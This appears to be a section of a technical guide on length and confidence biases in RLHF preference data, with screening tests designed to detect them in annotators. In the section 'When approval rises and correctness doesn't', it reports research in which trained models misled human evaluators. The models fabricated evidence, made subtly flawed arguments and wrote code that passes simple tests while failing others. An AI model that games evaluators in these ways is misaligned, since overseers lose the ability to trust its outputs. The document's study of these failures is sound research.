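When the penalty is small, a small difference in score has a large effect on behaviour. In the earlier pair, the worse answer is 300 words longer and scores 0.5 points higher. If the original model wrote each answer half the time, the trained model would write the worse one 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$, exactly as often as the annotators chose it. It would do so 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

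The same process can correct for random error. If the annotators had no length preference and 20% of their labels flipped by accident, only 64% of labels would favour the better answer. The reward model would still score that answer 0.57 points higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model would write it 99.7% of the time. Strong optimisation makes the model write the answer that most labels favour almost every time, which helps when that answer is the better one.

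Real training stops well short of this ideal, and a language model chooses among far more than two answers. A more general result describes how its behaviour starts to change. As the penalty weakens, the average length of its answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between length and reward among the answers it currently writes. Leaving confidence aside, this is

$$\text{Cov}(\text{length}, r) = b_q \cdot \text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality}) + b_l \cdot \text{Var}(\text{length})$$

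*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an equivalent result for sycophancy, in which a covariance under the original model determines the direction of the drift. The second term in the formula comes from a length preference. The first can be positive without such a preference, because longer answers may be better. Growth in length during training is therefore not enough to show that the reward is biased.

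Zhang and colleagues followed their injected formatting bias through this step. In one method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the language model learned from those pairs. The language model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both. They increased even with the reward model trained without injected pairs, which still had a slight preference for bold text.

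Formatting increased more when the language model kept producing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round of 20,000 prompts, the repeated version of DPO had produced about as much formatting bias as the one-off version with 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, also increased the bias more than one-off DPO did. The researchers suggest that adding bold text raises the score more easily than writing a better answer. Padding an answer or deleting "I think" probably also raises the score more easily than improving the answer.

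### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two terms of the formula. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic preferences over conversations). They then trained small Llama models with PPO and compared the answers before and after.

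The models learned to write more in all three cases. To see how much of the higher reward came from this, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. Any gain that remained couldn't come simply from writing longer answers. (Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

| Dataset | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Reward gain not explained by length |
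|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT result is the most striking of the three and the only one based on hired annotators' judgements, but it rests on limited data because few answers before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers used a stronger penalty that kept the two sets of answers closer together, still only 15.1% of the gain was independent of length.

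The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of human choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Training a language model with a reward model that detects little besides length will mostly make it write more, even if annotators have only a small length preference or none. Singhal and colleagues found that always guessing the longer answer predicted the labels only slightly better than chance, which also suggests that the reward model had exaggerated a weak pattern.

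The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO with the learned reward model achieved 58%, 58% and 63%. On this measure, the length formula, which ignored the question, worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

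The judges' own length bias doesn't fully explain this result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though they were longer than the answers from the model trained on the length formula. Training on the formula seems to have taught the model to write somewhat more descriptive answers, and the judges may have been right to prefer them. So a longer answer can be a real improvement, but this experiment gives little reason to attribute that improvement to the learned reward model.

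These 2023 results come from small models and weak reward models, and the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current systems. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had much weaker correlations with length and sometimes penalised it. Singhal's experiments are still useful because they show how the process can fail. The reward rises and a judge prefers the new answers, but almost all of the gain in reward comes from length.

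### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

The most worrying outcome would be a trained model that is no more accurate but persuades people that it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People judged whether the answer or program was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

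For the reading task, the researchers trained one language model with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. Zhang and colleagues analysed about 50,000 of these votes and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and that 39% of winners contained lists, compared with 32% of losers. Stronger chatbots may write longer and tidier answers, so some of this difference could reflect better answers rather than a preference for length or lists.

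For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem, instead of using a learned reward model. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests. The reward correlated more strongly with human judgements (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Human approval rose in all of them.

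| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions can't explain the change. The trained models presented their wrong answers more convincingly. In the reading task, they invented or selected supporting evidence and made consistent arguments with subtle flaws. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed simple tests while failing others.

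Time pressure made these mistakes more likely. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read in that time. Experts with no time limit would presumably have caught more errors, but annotators who label preference data often work quickly too.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary length and confident wording separately, and the strategies they describe are more elaborate than either, so the experiment doesn't show that either cue caused the rise in approval. It is better evidence for the general mechanism, in which the reward has the same weakness as the people it imitates and training produces answers that exploit it. The models were also small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a modern system is uncertain.

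Evidence about confidence is more mixed. Leng and colleagues found that models stated high confidence more often after PPO or DPO training than before. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Their results for ordinary PPO vary, although they describe it as increasing this error. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it rose in five of the six comparisons in which the model answered without first reasoning, though by less than two percentage points each time.

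Calibration error can fall because a model becomes more accurate, even if it remains overconfident. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its calibration error fell from 44% to 26%. The two changes are almost equal, which suggests that the model was close to fully confident both before and after PPO. It was right more often but no better at indicating when it might be wrong.

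Human evaluation after training can miss these problems if the evaluators rely on the same cues as the annotators. In the reading and programming experiments, a developer who looked only at approval would have seen an improvement of 6 to 14 points. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell that the models had barely improved.

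## What the usual screening tests miss

Developers often test annotators before giving them real work. Someone who prefers longer answers would pass most of the common tests, because these check whether a person pays attention, repeats their choices or agrees with others. Known-answer tests and comparisons with researchers can catch an extreme length preference, but they can miss a moderate one or even reward it.

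The table applies each test to the length-follower, the earlier example of an annotator who picks the longer answer 95% of the time.

| Test | What it measures | What it catches | Would a length-follower pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval history | How often earlier clients accepted the person's work | Spam and unfinished work | Yes |
| Attention checks | Whether the person reads the text and instructions | Random clicking | Usually, if they still reject obviously bad answers |
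| Repeated items | Self-consistency | Random or careless choices | Yes, easily |
| Gold items | Accuracy on pairs with known answers | People who can't do the task | Yes, if the longer answer is usually the right one |
| Agreement with researchers | How often the person makes the developer's own choice | Misread instructions | Only if the researchers usually chose the longer answer |
| Background questionnaire | Education, experience and opinions | Missing expertise | Yes |

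### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed public documents on six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He found few details about how the companies select and train annotators. For OpenAI, the details come from the InstructGPT paper, and he found nothing further for GPT-4 or later models.

Ouyang and colleagues describe four criteria for choosing InstructGPT's annotators:

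1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared their flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with theirs.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

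OpenAI used "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third, but made the final choice of annotators subjectively. Three of the four selection criteria concern sensitive content, because OpenAI mainly wanted people who would notice it and respond well. Only the ranking test could have revealed a preference for length.

The annotators who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77% of the time. There is no sign that screening produced a more consistent group. This doesn't show that screening did harm, since the two groups may have judged different comparisons and higher agreement doesn't mean higher accuracy.

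The annotators also had largely the same preferences, whether for quality or for cues. Reward models trained on four fifths of the annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for annotators in the training set.

### Approval history and attention checks

Online work platforms give each worker an approval rating, which records how often earlier clients accepted their work. A client without an answer key can reject an empty or nonsensical submission, but has little reason to reject a label that favours a plausible long answer. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who missed many errors in assertive answers all had 100% approval ratings.

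Anthropic's early preference data came largely from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic selected the most prolific of them and did not filter by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Selecting for output could favour workers who judge by length because it is quicker than checking facts, although prolific workers may just be experienced.

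Attention checks include instructions hidden in the text and pairs with one obviously bad answer. Hosking and colleagues used answers to the wrong prompt, and annotators almost always rated these lower. People with a strong length preference can pass such checks because the quality gap is so large. The annotator in the first example has a quality weight of 1 and a length weight of 1 per hundred words. If the bad answer is 200 words longer but five points worse, the good one still leads by three points, and this annotator chooses it 95% of the time. When the quality gap is only one point, the same annotator usually chooses the worse answer, as shown earlier.

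An annotator who ignored content and always chose the longer answer would fail screening questions where the bad answer was longer, but one who relied on length only when both answers looked reasonable would pass.

### Repeated items

Showing annotators some pairs twice measures how often they make the same choice again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between to make the first choice harder to remember. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one person's consistency. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

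Suppose a test has 20 repeated pairs and requires the same choice on at least 14. If annotators judge a pair independently each time, the length-follower repeats 90.5% of choices and passes the test 99.8% of the time. A careful annotator who is right on 75% of pairs repeats only 62.5% of choices and passes 33% of the time. Real careful annotators would probably do better, because someone who gets a pair wrong through lack of knowledge tends to get it wrong again, but the test would still fail to screen out the length-follower.

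Ghafouri and colleagues propose three more consistency tests: rewording an item, changing the order of presentation, and asking about different items that involve the same value. An annotator who picks the longer answer passes these too, as long as the same answer remains the longer one.

These tests do find faults. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings described earlier, an annotator's ratings of two prompts that made the same request in different words differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person rated two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so the two kinds of test aren't interchangeable.

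To study what happens when a project removes inconsistent annotators, they grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Removing annotators with high ratios flipped the 18.6% of harm verdicts mentioned earlier, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

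An annotator can also get a good ratio by following a crude rule. One who gives every prompt about self-harm a rating of 100 gets a ratio of zero for that theme, even if some of the prompts are much more harmful than others.

The study's annotators gave unstable ratings, often on questions of harm or personal values. An annotator who prefers longer answers has almost the opposite fault, choosing consistently between answers, one of which may be demonstrably wrong.

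Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency tests miss annotators who steadily apply their own interpretation of a criterion. To find them, the researchers suggest interviewing annotators about how they decide, or testing whether groups of annotators respond differently to the same items. Comparing groups can reveal a length preference that only some groups have, but not one that they all share. Interviews could reveal a shared preference if annotators know they are judging by length.

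### Gold items

A gold item is a pair whose better answer the developer already knows, so it tests accuracy directly. The result still depends on how often the better answer is also the longer one. If this is true of 80% of the gold items, the length-follower scores

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

A careful annotator who has no length preference and is right on 75% of pairs scores 75% on the gold items. The table shows scores for other mixes of gold items and includes the earlier annotator with a moderate length preference, who is right on 90% of aligned pairs and 60% of conflict pairs.

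| Gold items whose longer answer is better | Careful annotator | Moderate length preference | Length-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 68% |
| 80% | 75% | 84% | 77% |
| 90% | 75% | 87% | 86% |

A balanced set easily exposes the length-follower, but the annotator with a moderate preference scores as well as the careful annotator on that set and higher on every other set. Suppose the developer uses 40 items, the longer answer is better in 80% of them, and passing requires 30 correct. The length-follower passes about 84% of the time and the careful annotator about 58%.

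The 80% figure is plausible, even though people chose the longer answer only 54% to 60% of the time in the preference datasets described earlier, because gold items aren't a random sample. Developers want pairs in which the better answer is undisputed, and an easy way to make one is to set a full, correct answer against a short or incomplete one.

The way a project chooses its gold items can also introduce a skew. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project in which the data company Scale AI managed the annotators. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, then used the items on which several of them agreed as gold items. It mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

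If the trusted annotators have a moderate length preference, this procedure passes it on. In the earlier example, three such annotators favoured the longer answer in 79% of the pairs on which they all agreed, although the longer answer was better in only half of the original pairs. The length-follower would score 76% against those labels, and the careful annotator 72%. Items on which people agree are often easier than average, so real careful annotators would probably score higher. A stricter pass mark could then exclude the length-follower, but would be less effective against a moderate preference.

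Scale's benchmark items came from the original language model, while the real items came increasingly from the model being trained. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that this made the two distinguishable, so annotators could in principle have taken more care over the benchmark. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and annotators could fool the filter with simple strategies when most ratings clustered around values such as 7 and 8.

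### Agreement with researchers

Scale's quality control didn't prevent a large mismatch between annotators and researchers. Annotators chose the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with annotators only about 40%. (The paper is inconsistent about the exact figures for its two tasks, which lie between 38% and 46%.)

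The summarisation models trained by Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is accurate.

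Copying, like length, often goes with quality. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Rewarding copied sentences was therefore a sensible shortcut, but it wasn't the standard of quality the researchers wanted.

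In OpenAI's next summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues made agreement with researchers central to the process. New annotators labelled a shared set of summaries during paid training. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement. During the main work, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which made it harder to choose without reading.

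On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This is a clear improvement on the earlier project, although the figures aren't directly comparable because annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four.

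Comparing annotators' choices with researchers' choices would expose an extreme length preference. The length-follower could reach InstructGPT's 75% cutoff only if the researchers had chosen the longer answer in at least 78% of the test comparisons. In the summarisation project, researchers chose the longer of two summaries by the same model about 56% of the time. At that rate, the length-follower would agree with them only 55% of the time and fail.

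A moderate preference that researchers share is harder to detect. Suppose the researchers and one candidate all have the moderate length preference from the table, while another candidate is careful and has none. Half the pairs are aligned, and everyone is right on 75% of pairs. The biased candidate agrees with a researcher on 67% of pairs and the careful candidate on 62.5%, so a developer who selected for agreement would choose the biased one.

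Stiennon and colleagues report that removing annotators with low agreement "did not help" their reward model either, and that filtering the data generally made it less accurate. It was better to keep even the labels that annotators were less confident in. This makes sense if the errors in the removed labels were mostly random, because a reward model can average those out. The result doesn't show whether the remaining annotators shared a preference for length. If the labels used to measure the reward model's accuracy reflected the same preference, a model that copied it would look more accurate.

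The team also checked whether annotators' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones, and the team tracked how often annotators preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. A sudden increase in annotators' preference for length might have changed the rate, but a preference they had from the start would not.

### Background questionnaires

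Developers may also ask candidates about their education, experience or opinions. The fourth InstructGPT criterion, for example, asked candidates to assess their own ability to identify sensitive speech. It did not cover how they compare answers.

Personal traits seem to predict inconsistency poorly. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio of 97 PluriHarms annotators from their age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits. None of these had more than a small effect, so a questionnaire would have identified few of the inconsistent annotators. Differences between annotators accounted for about 11% of the variance that these traits left unexplained, and differences between harm themes accounted for about half.

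A length preference could be easier to predict, because it may be a more stable habit, but this study doesn't test that. Questionnaires are more useful for finding people whose relevant knowledge can limit the damage from a length preference without removing the preference. Suppose an expert has the same length preference as the annotator in the first example, but a quality weight of 3 instead of 1. When the better answer scores one point higher on quality but is 200 words shorter, the expert chooses it 73% of the time instead of 27%.

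## Screening tests that separate surface features from correctness

A developer can detect a preference for length or confident wording before labelling starts by testing candidate annotators on pairs of answers in which these features vary independently of correctness. The correct answer has the feature in half of the pairs (aligned pairs), and the wrong answer has it in the other half (conflict pairs). Ordinary gold items often include too few conflict pairs to reveal the preference.

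This *crossed test* is easy to score but hard to write fairly, and 40 pairs give only a rough estimate for one person.

### Building the test

The developer first chooses questions with checkable answers, such as questions of fact, arithmetic problems or short programs. The questions should be about as hard as the real work, and candidates should have the same time and tools as they would on the job. If the questions are too easy, even people with a strong length preference will choose correctly.

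Each question needs a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in short and long versions with both hedged and assertive wording, for a total of eight versions. For the question "Which planet has the shortest day?", the correct answer is Jupiter and a tempting wrong answer is Mercury.

| Version | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short, assertive | It's definitely Jupiter. | It's definitely Mercury. |
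| Short, hedged | I think it's Jupiter. | I think it's Mercury. |
| Long, assertive | It's definitely Jupiter. A planet's day is the time it takes to turn once on its axis, and this varies a lot between planets. | It's definitely Mercury. A planet's day is the time it takes to turn once on its axis, and this varies a lot between planets. |
| Long, hedged | I think it's Jupiter, followed by the same explanation | I think it's Mercury, followed by the same explanation |

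The extra sentence is true and identical in both columns, so it adds length without giving anyone a reason to choose Jupiter.

The eight versions allow 16 pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one. Four of these are enough to measure both cues.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, assertive | Short, hedged | Aligned | Aligned |
| Long, hedged | Short, assertive | Aligned | Conflict |
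| Short, assertive | Long, hedged | Conflict | Aligned |
| Short, hedged | Long, assertive | Conflict | Conflict |

With ten questions in each row, a candidate judges 40 pairs. For length, 20 pairs are aligned and 20 are in conflict, and the same is true for confidence. Each length group contains the same mix of tones, so a confidence preference doesn't look like a length preference. The developer should also include some pairs in which both answers have the same length and tone, to measure how well the candidate judges correctness without those cues.

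Each candidate should see a question only once, because someone who has looked up an answer will remember it. Different candidates should get different versions, so that each question appears in an aligned pair for some and a conflict pair for others. Otherwise the harder questions could end up mostly in the conflict pairs and make the whole pool look biased.

The order of the two answers must be random. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked people to choose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. One volunteer picked "Response 1" every time. Because the order was random, this volunteer chose the formatted version 14 times and the plain one 16 times. If the formatted version had always come first, the volunteer would have seemed to prefer formatting every time.

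Finally, the developer mixes the test pairs with ordinary items so that candidates don't notice a series of similar answers and work out what the test measures.

Fein and colleagues ran the closest published test of this kind, on reward models. It didn't include long versions of the wrong solutions. A test for annotators needs those too, because long wrong answers mislead people who prefer length. The standard Fein and colleagues used also suits people. It allows a reward model to respond to length, as long as extra length doesn't make it prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

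### Rewriting answers twice

Writing eight versions by hand is manageable for one-line answers, but not for answers of several hundred words. A language model can do the rewriting, but it usually changes more than the developer asked for. It may correct spelling or grammar while making an answer longer. If the candidate then compares the original with the rewrite, a preference for tidy writing will look like a preference for length.

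Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this problem by rewriting every answer twice. Starting from a short answer $y$, the model first makes it long, then makes the long version short again. The developer discards the original and compares the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues designed the method to measure reward models, where the effect of length on the score $r$ is the average of

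$$r\big(\text{Re}(y, \text{long})\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{long}), \text{short})\big)$$

Here $\text{Re}(y, \text{long})$ is the model's longer rewrite of $y$. The model has rewritten both texts in the formula, so both have its tidy spelling, and the effect of that spelling cancels out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose a feature they could assume had no effect on a reward model's score, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews to start with the other kind of letter, and to rewrite them again to switch back. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 for the original to −5.6 for the first rewrite and stayed at −5.6 for the second. Comparing originals with first rewrites therefore made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the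 score, and this false effect grew as the researchers added more typos. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect close to zero however many typos they added.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of scores for long and short answers would suggest. Some of the apparent length bias must therefore come from other differences between long and short answers, and the same could be true of annotators.

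The second rewrite removes unwanted changes only if the model makes the same kinds of unwanted change whether it is lengthening or shortening an answer, and if those changes affect the score equally in long and short answers. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first condition, but adding information doesn't, because a model tends to add details when it lengthens a text and remove them when it shortens it.

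Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to write the pairs they showed to people, but in one of their examples the two answers differ in more than length. The short answer mentions that exercise "reduces stress". The long one refers to "notable reductions in cortisol levels" and recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day, which adds both jargon and a new claim. If many pairs were like this, people may have rejected some of the longer versions because of the jargon, which they clearly disliked in a separate part of the study.

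A person therefore needs to read every pair to check that both versions make the same claims. This checking will probably cost more than the rewriting, since Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. Hedges are easier to control. Fein and colleagues put the same uncertain phrase in front of an answer. A test for people should use several phrases, though, so that candidates don't recognise one.

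### Telling a love of length from a preference for complete answers

An annotator who chooses long answers may like length itself or may want complete answers. Soumik separated these explanations using *expansion pairs* and *truncation pairs*. He built them to test AI judges, so using them to screen people is an adaptation. Nobody seems to have published results for human annotators.

An expansion pair contains a base answer, averaging 64 words, and a version that a language model expanded to about 178 words without adding facts. A good judge should call it a tie or slightly prefer the shorter answer. A truncation pair contains a thorough answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 182, so the longer answer is better. In both kinds of pair, the longer text is two to three times as long as the shorter one, so the two kinds differ mainly in whether the extra words are useful.

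An annotator who simply prefers length chooses the longer answer in both kinds of pair. One who wants complete answers chooses the longer answer in the truncation pairs but not in the expansion pairs. One who notices neither length nor content has no preference in the expansion pairs and chooses correctly about half the time in the truncation pairs.

The table shows Soumik's results for five AI judges. The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

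| AI judge | Expansion score | Chose the complete answer in truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognised complete answers, but the first two also clearly favoured filler. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but that is less certain. With 50 expansion pairs, the score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance.

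A developer would need to change these pairs before using them with people. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the base. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, but their longer answers contain no added filler, so they don't test what he intended. A developer can avoid this by counting words and replacing faulty pairs. In the truncation pairs, the complete answer always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%. The truncated answers are also easy to spot because they stop abruptly. Removing a necessary step from the middle would show more clearly whether an annotator reads the content.

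### Scoring an annotator

The simplest score is the *aligned–conflict gap*, which is an annotator's accuracy on aligned pairs minus their accuracy on conflict pairs. If an annotator is right on 90% of aligned pairs and 60% of conflict pairs, the gap is 0.30. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the two accuracies and $n_a$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of pairs. With 20 pairs of each kind, this is $\sqrt{0.0045 + 0.012}$, or about 0.13. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. With 40 pairs of each kind the standard error falls to 0.09, and the range is about 0.12 to 0.48. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the annotator would have to judge about 130 pairs of each kind.

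A logistic regression gives more detail because it estimates the annotator's cue weights directly. The earlier formula for an annotator who uses cues becomes

$$P(\text{choose the correct answer}) = \sigma(b_q + b_l \cdot L + b_c \cdot C)$$

$L$ is 1 when the correct answer is longer, −1 when the wrong answer is longer, and 0 when their lengths are equal. $C$ takes the same values for assertive wording. Because every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, $b_q$ now measures how strongly correctness affects the choice.

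If we ignore confidence, the annotator in the example has a $b_q$ of 1.3 and a $b_l$ of 0.9. Correctness outweighs length, so the annotator usually chooses the right answer even when the wrong one is longer. But the estimate of 0.9 applies to the length difference used in the test. If the effect grew in proportion to that difference, doubling it would give 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5, and the annotator would choose the correct answer only 38% of the time. The test pairs should therefore differ in length about as much as the answers in the real work do.

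A regression fitted to one annotator can fail with so few pairs. An annotator who is right on 90% of aligned pairs will get all 20 correct about 12% of the time. The regression then has no finite best estimate, because a larger length weight always fits slightly better. Fitting all the annotators in one model avoids this, but it pulls each person's estimate towards the pool's average, which may itself be biased.

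A third measure uses pairs of equal quality, such as two versions of the same correct answer with different amounts of filler. An annotator with no length preference should choose the longer version about half the time or call the pair a tie. The annotator in the example would choose the longer version about 71% of the time. This measure isolates length well, but a preference for longer versions here isn't enough reason to reject an annotator, because someone might use length to break ties and still never choose a wrong answer because it is longer.

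Equal-quality pairs work less well for confidence, because the right tone depends on whether the answer is correct. By the standard Fein and colleagues used, an annotator should prefer the assertive version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. An annotator who chooses the assertive version in both cases is reacting to tone, and a developer can detect this only by scoring the two cases separately.

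### Cutoffs and false rejections

Suppose a developer rejects every annotator with a length gap above 0.20. The table shows how often the developer would reject a careful annotator, who is right on 75% of both kinds of pair, and the annotator with the 0.30 gap.

| | 20 pairs of each kind | 40 pairs of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator rejected | 5% | 1% |
| Annotator with a length preference rejected | 72% | 83% |

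The effect of a 5% false rejection rate depends on how common the bias is. If 10 of 200 candidates have the length preference, the shorter test rejects about 7 of them and about 10 of the 190 careful candidates, so most of the people it rejects have no bias. The longer test rejects about 8 biased candidates and 3 careful ones. If half the candidates had the preference, the shorter test would reject about 72 biased candidates and only 5 careful ones.

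The highest score in a large group is especially misleading. If 100 careful annotators took the shorter test, the largest gap among them would typically be about 0.34, even if none had a length preference. Also testing for a preference for confident wording gives each careful annotator a second chance to fail by bad luck, which raises the false rejection rate from 5% to about 10%.

A developer can limit these errors by giving a second set of pairs, with new questions, only to candidates whose gap is above the cutoff, and then deciding based on both sets combined. This reduces false rejections to about 1%, and most candidates still judge only 40 pairs, which cost $20 per person at the earlier price of $0.50 a label. Some biased candidates will still pass the first set by luck.

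The developer needs a minimum accuracy as well as a cutoff on the gap, because someone who clicks at random has a true gap of zero. The cutoff should apply in both directions, because an annotator who always prefers the shorter answer has a gap of −1 and is as unreliable as one who always prefers the longer answer.

### When the whole pool shares the preference

Many selection procedures compare candidates with each other, for instance by rejecting the worst 10%. This fails if every candidate has the same bias. If they all have a true gap of 0.30, their measured gaps will still vary because each person judged only a few pairs. The developer will therefore reject 10% of them by chance, and the remaining pool will still have a true gap of 0.30.

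The standard therefore has to be absolute, so the developer should decide before the test what gap and what accuracy on conflict pairs are acceptable. The correct answers should come from a source that doesn't depend on annotators' votes. For the pool, 50% accuracy on conflict pairs is a natural minimum, because below that, collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A shared preference is much easier to measure than an individual one. If 50 people each judge 20 pairs of each kind, the standard error of their average gap is only about 0.02, provided the test uses many different questions. A developer can therefore find out whether the pool is biased even when the results for a particular annotator are inconclusive.

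If the average gap is large, replacing a few annotators won't help much. The developer has to change something that affects everyone, such as the instructions, the time allowed, the tools or where the project recruits.

### Training, tools or rejection

The right response depends on why the annotator failed. Accuracy on pairs of equal length helps distinguish the possible reasons. The table uses the same two weights as before, with one or both set to zero where the annotator doesn't use the corresponding information.

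| Annotator | Correct answer longer | Equal length | Wrong answer longer | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correctness | 79% | 79% | 79% | Accept |
| Judges correctness but also favours length | 90% | 79% | 60% | Practice with feedback |
| Can't check the answers and goes by length | 71% | 50% | 29% | Search tools, more time or another subject |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | Reject |

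The annotators in the second and third rows have the same length weight. The third has a larger gap, 0.42 instead of 0.30, only because they don't know enough to tell which answer is correct. An expert with that length weight and a $b_q$ of 3 would have a gap of 0.09. So a large gap can be a sign of missing knowledge, and an annotator with a small gap may still prefer longer answers.

There is little direct evidence on how to train annotators to ignore a cue. The best available evidence comes from research on rating employees' performance. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, describe several approaches. In *rater error training*, a trainer explains common biases and how to avoid them. In *frame-of-reference training*, raters learn a shared standard by judging examples and comparing their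 ratings with those of experts.

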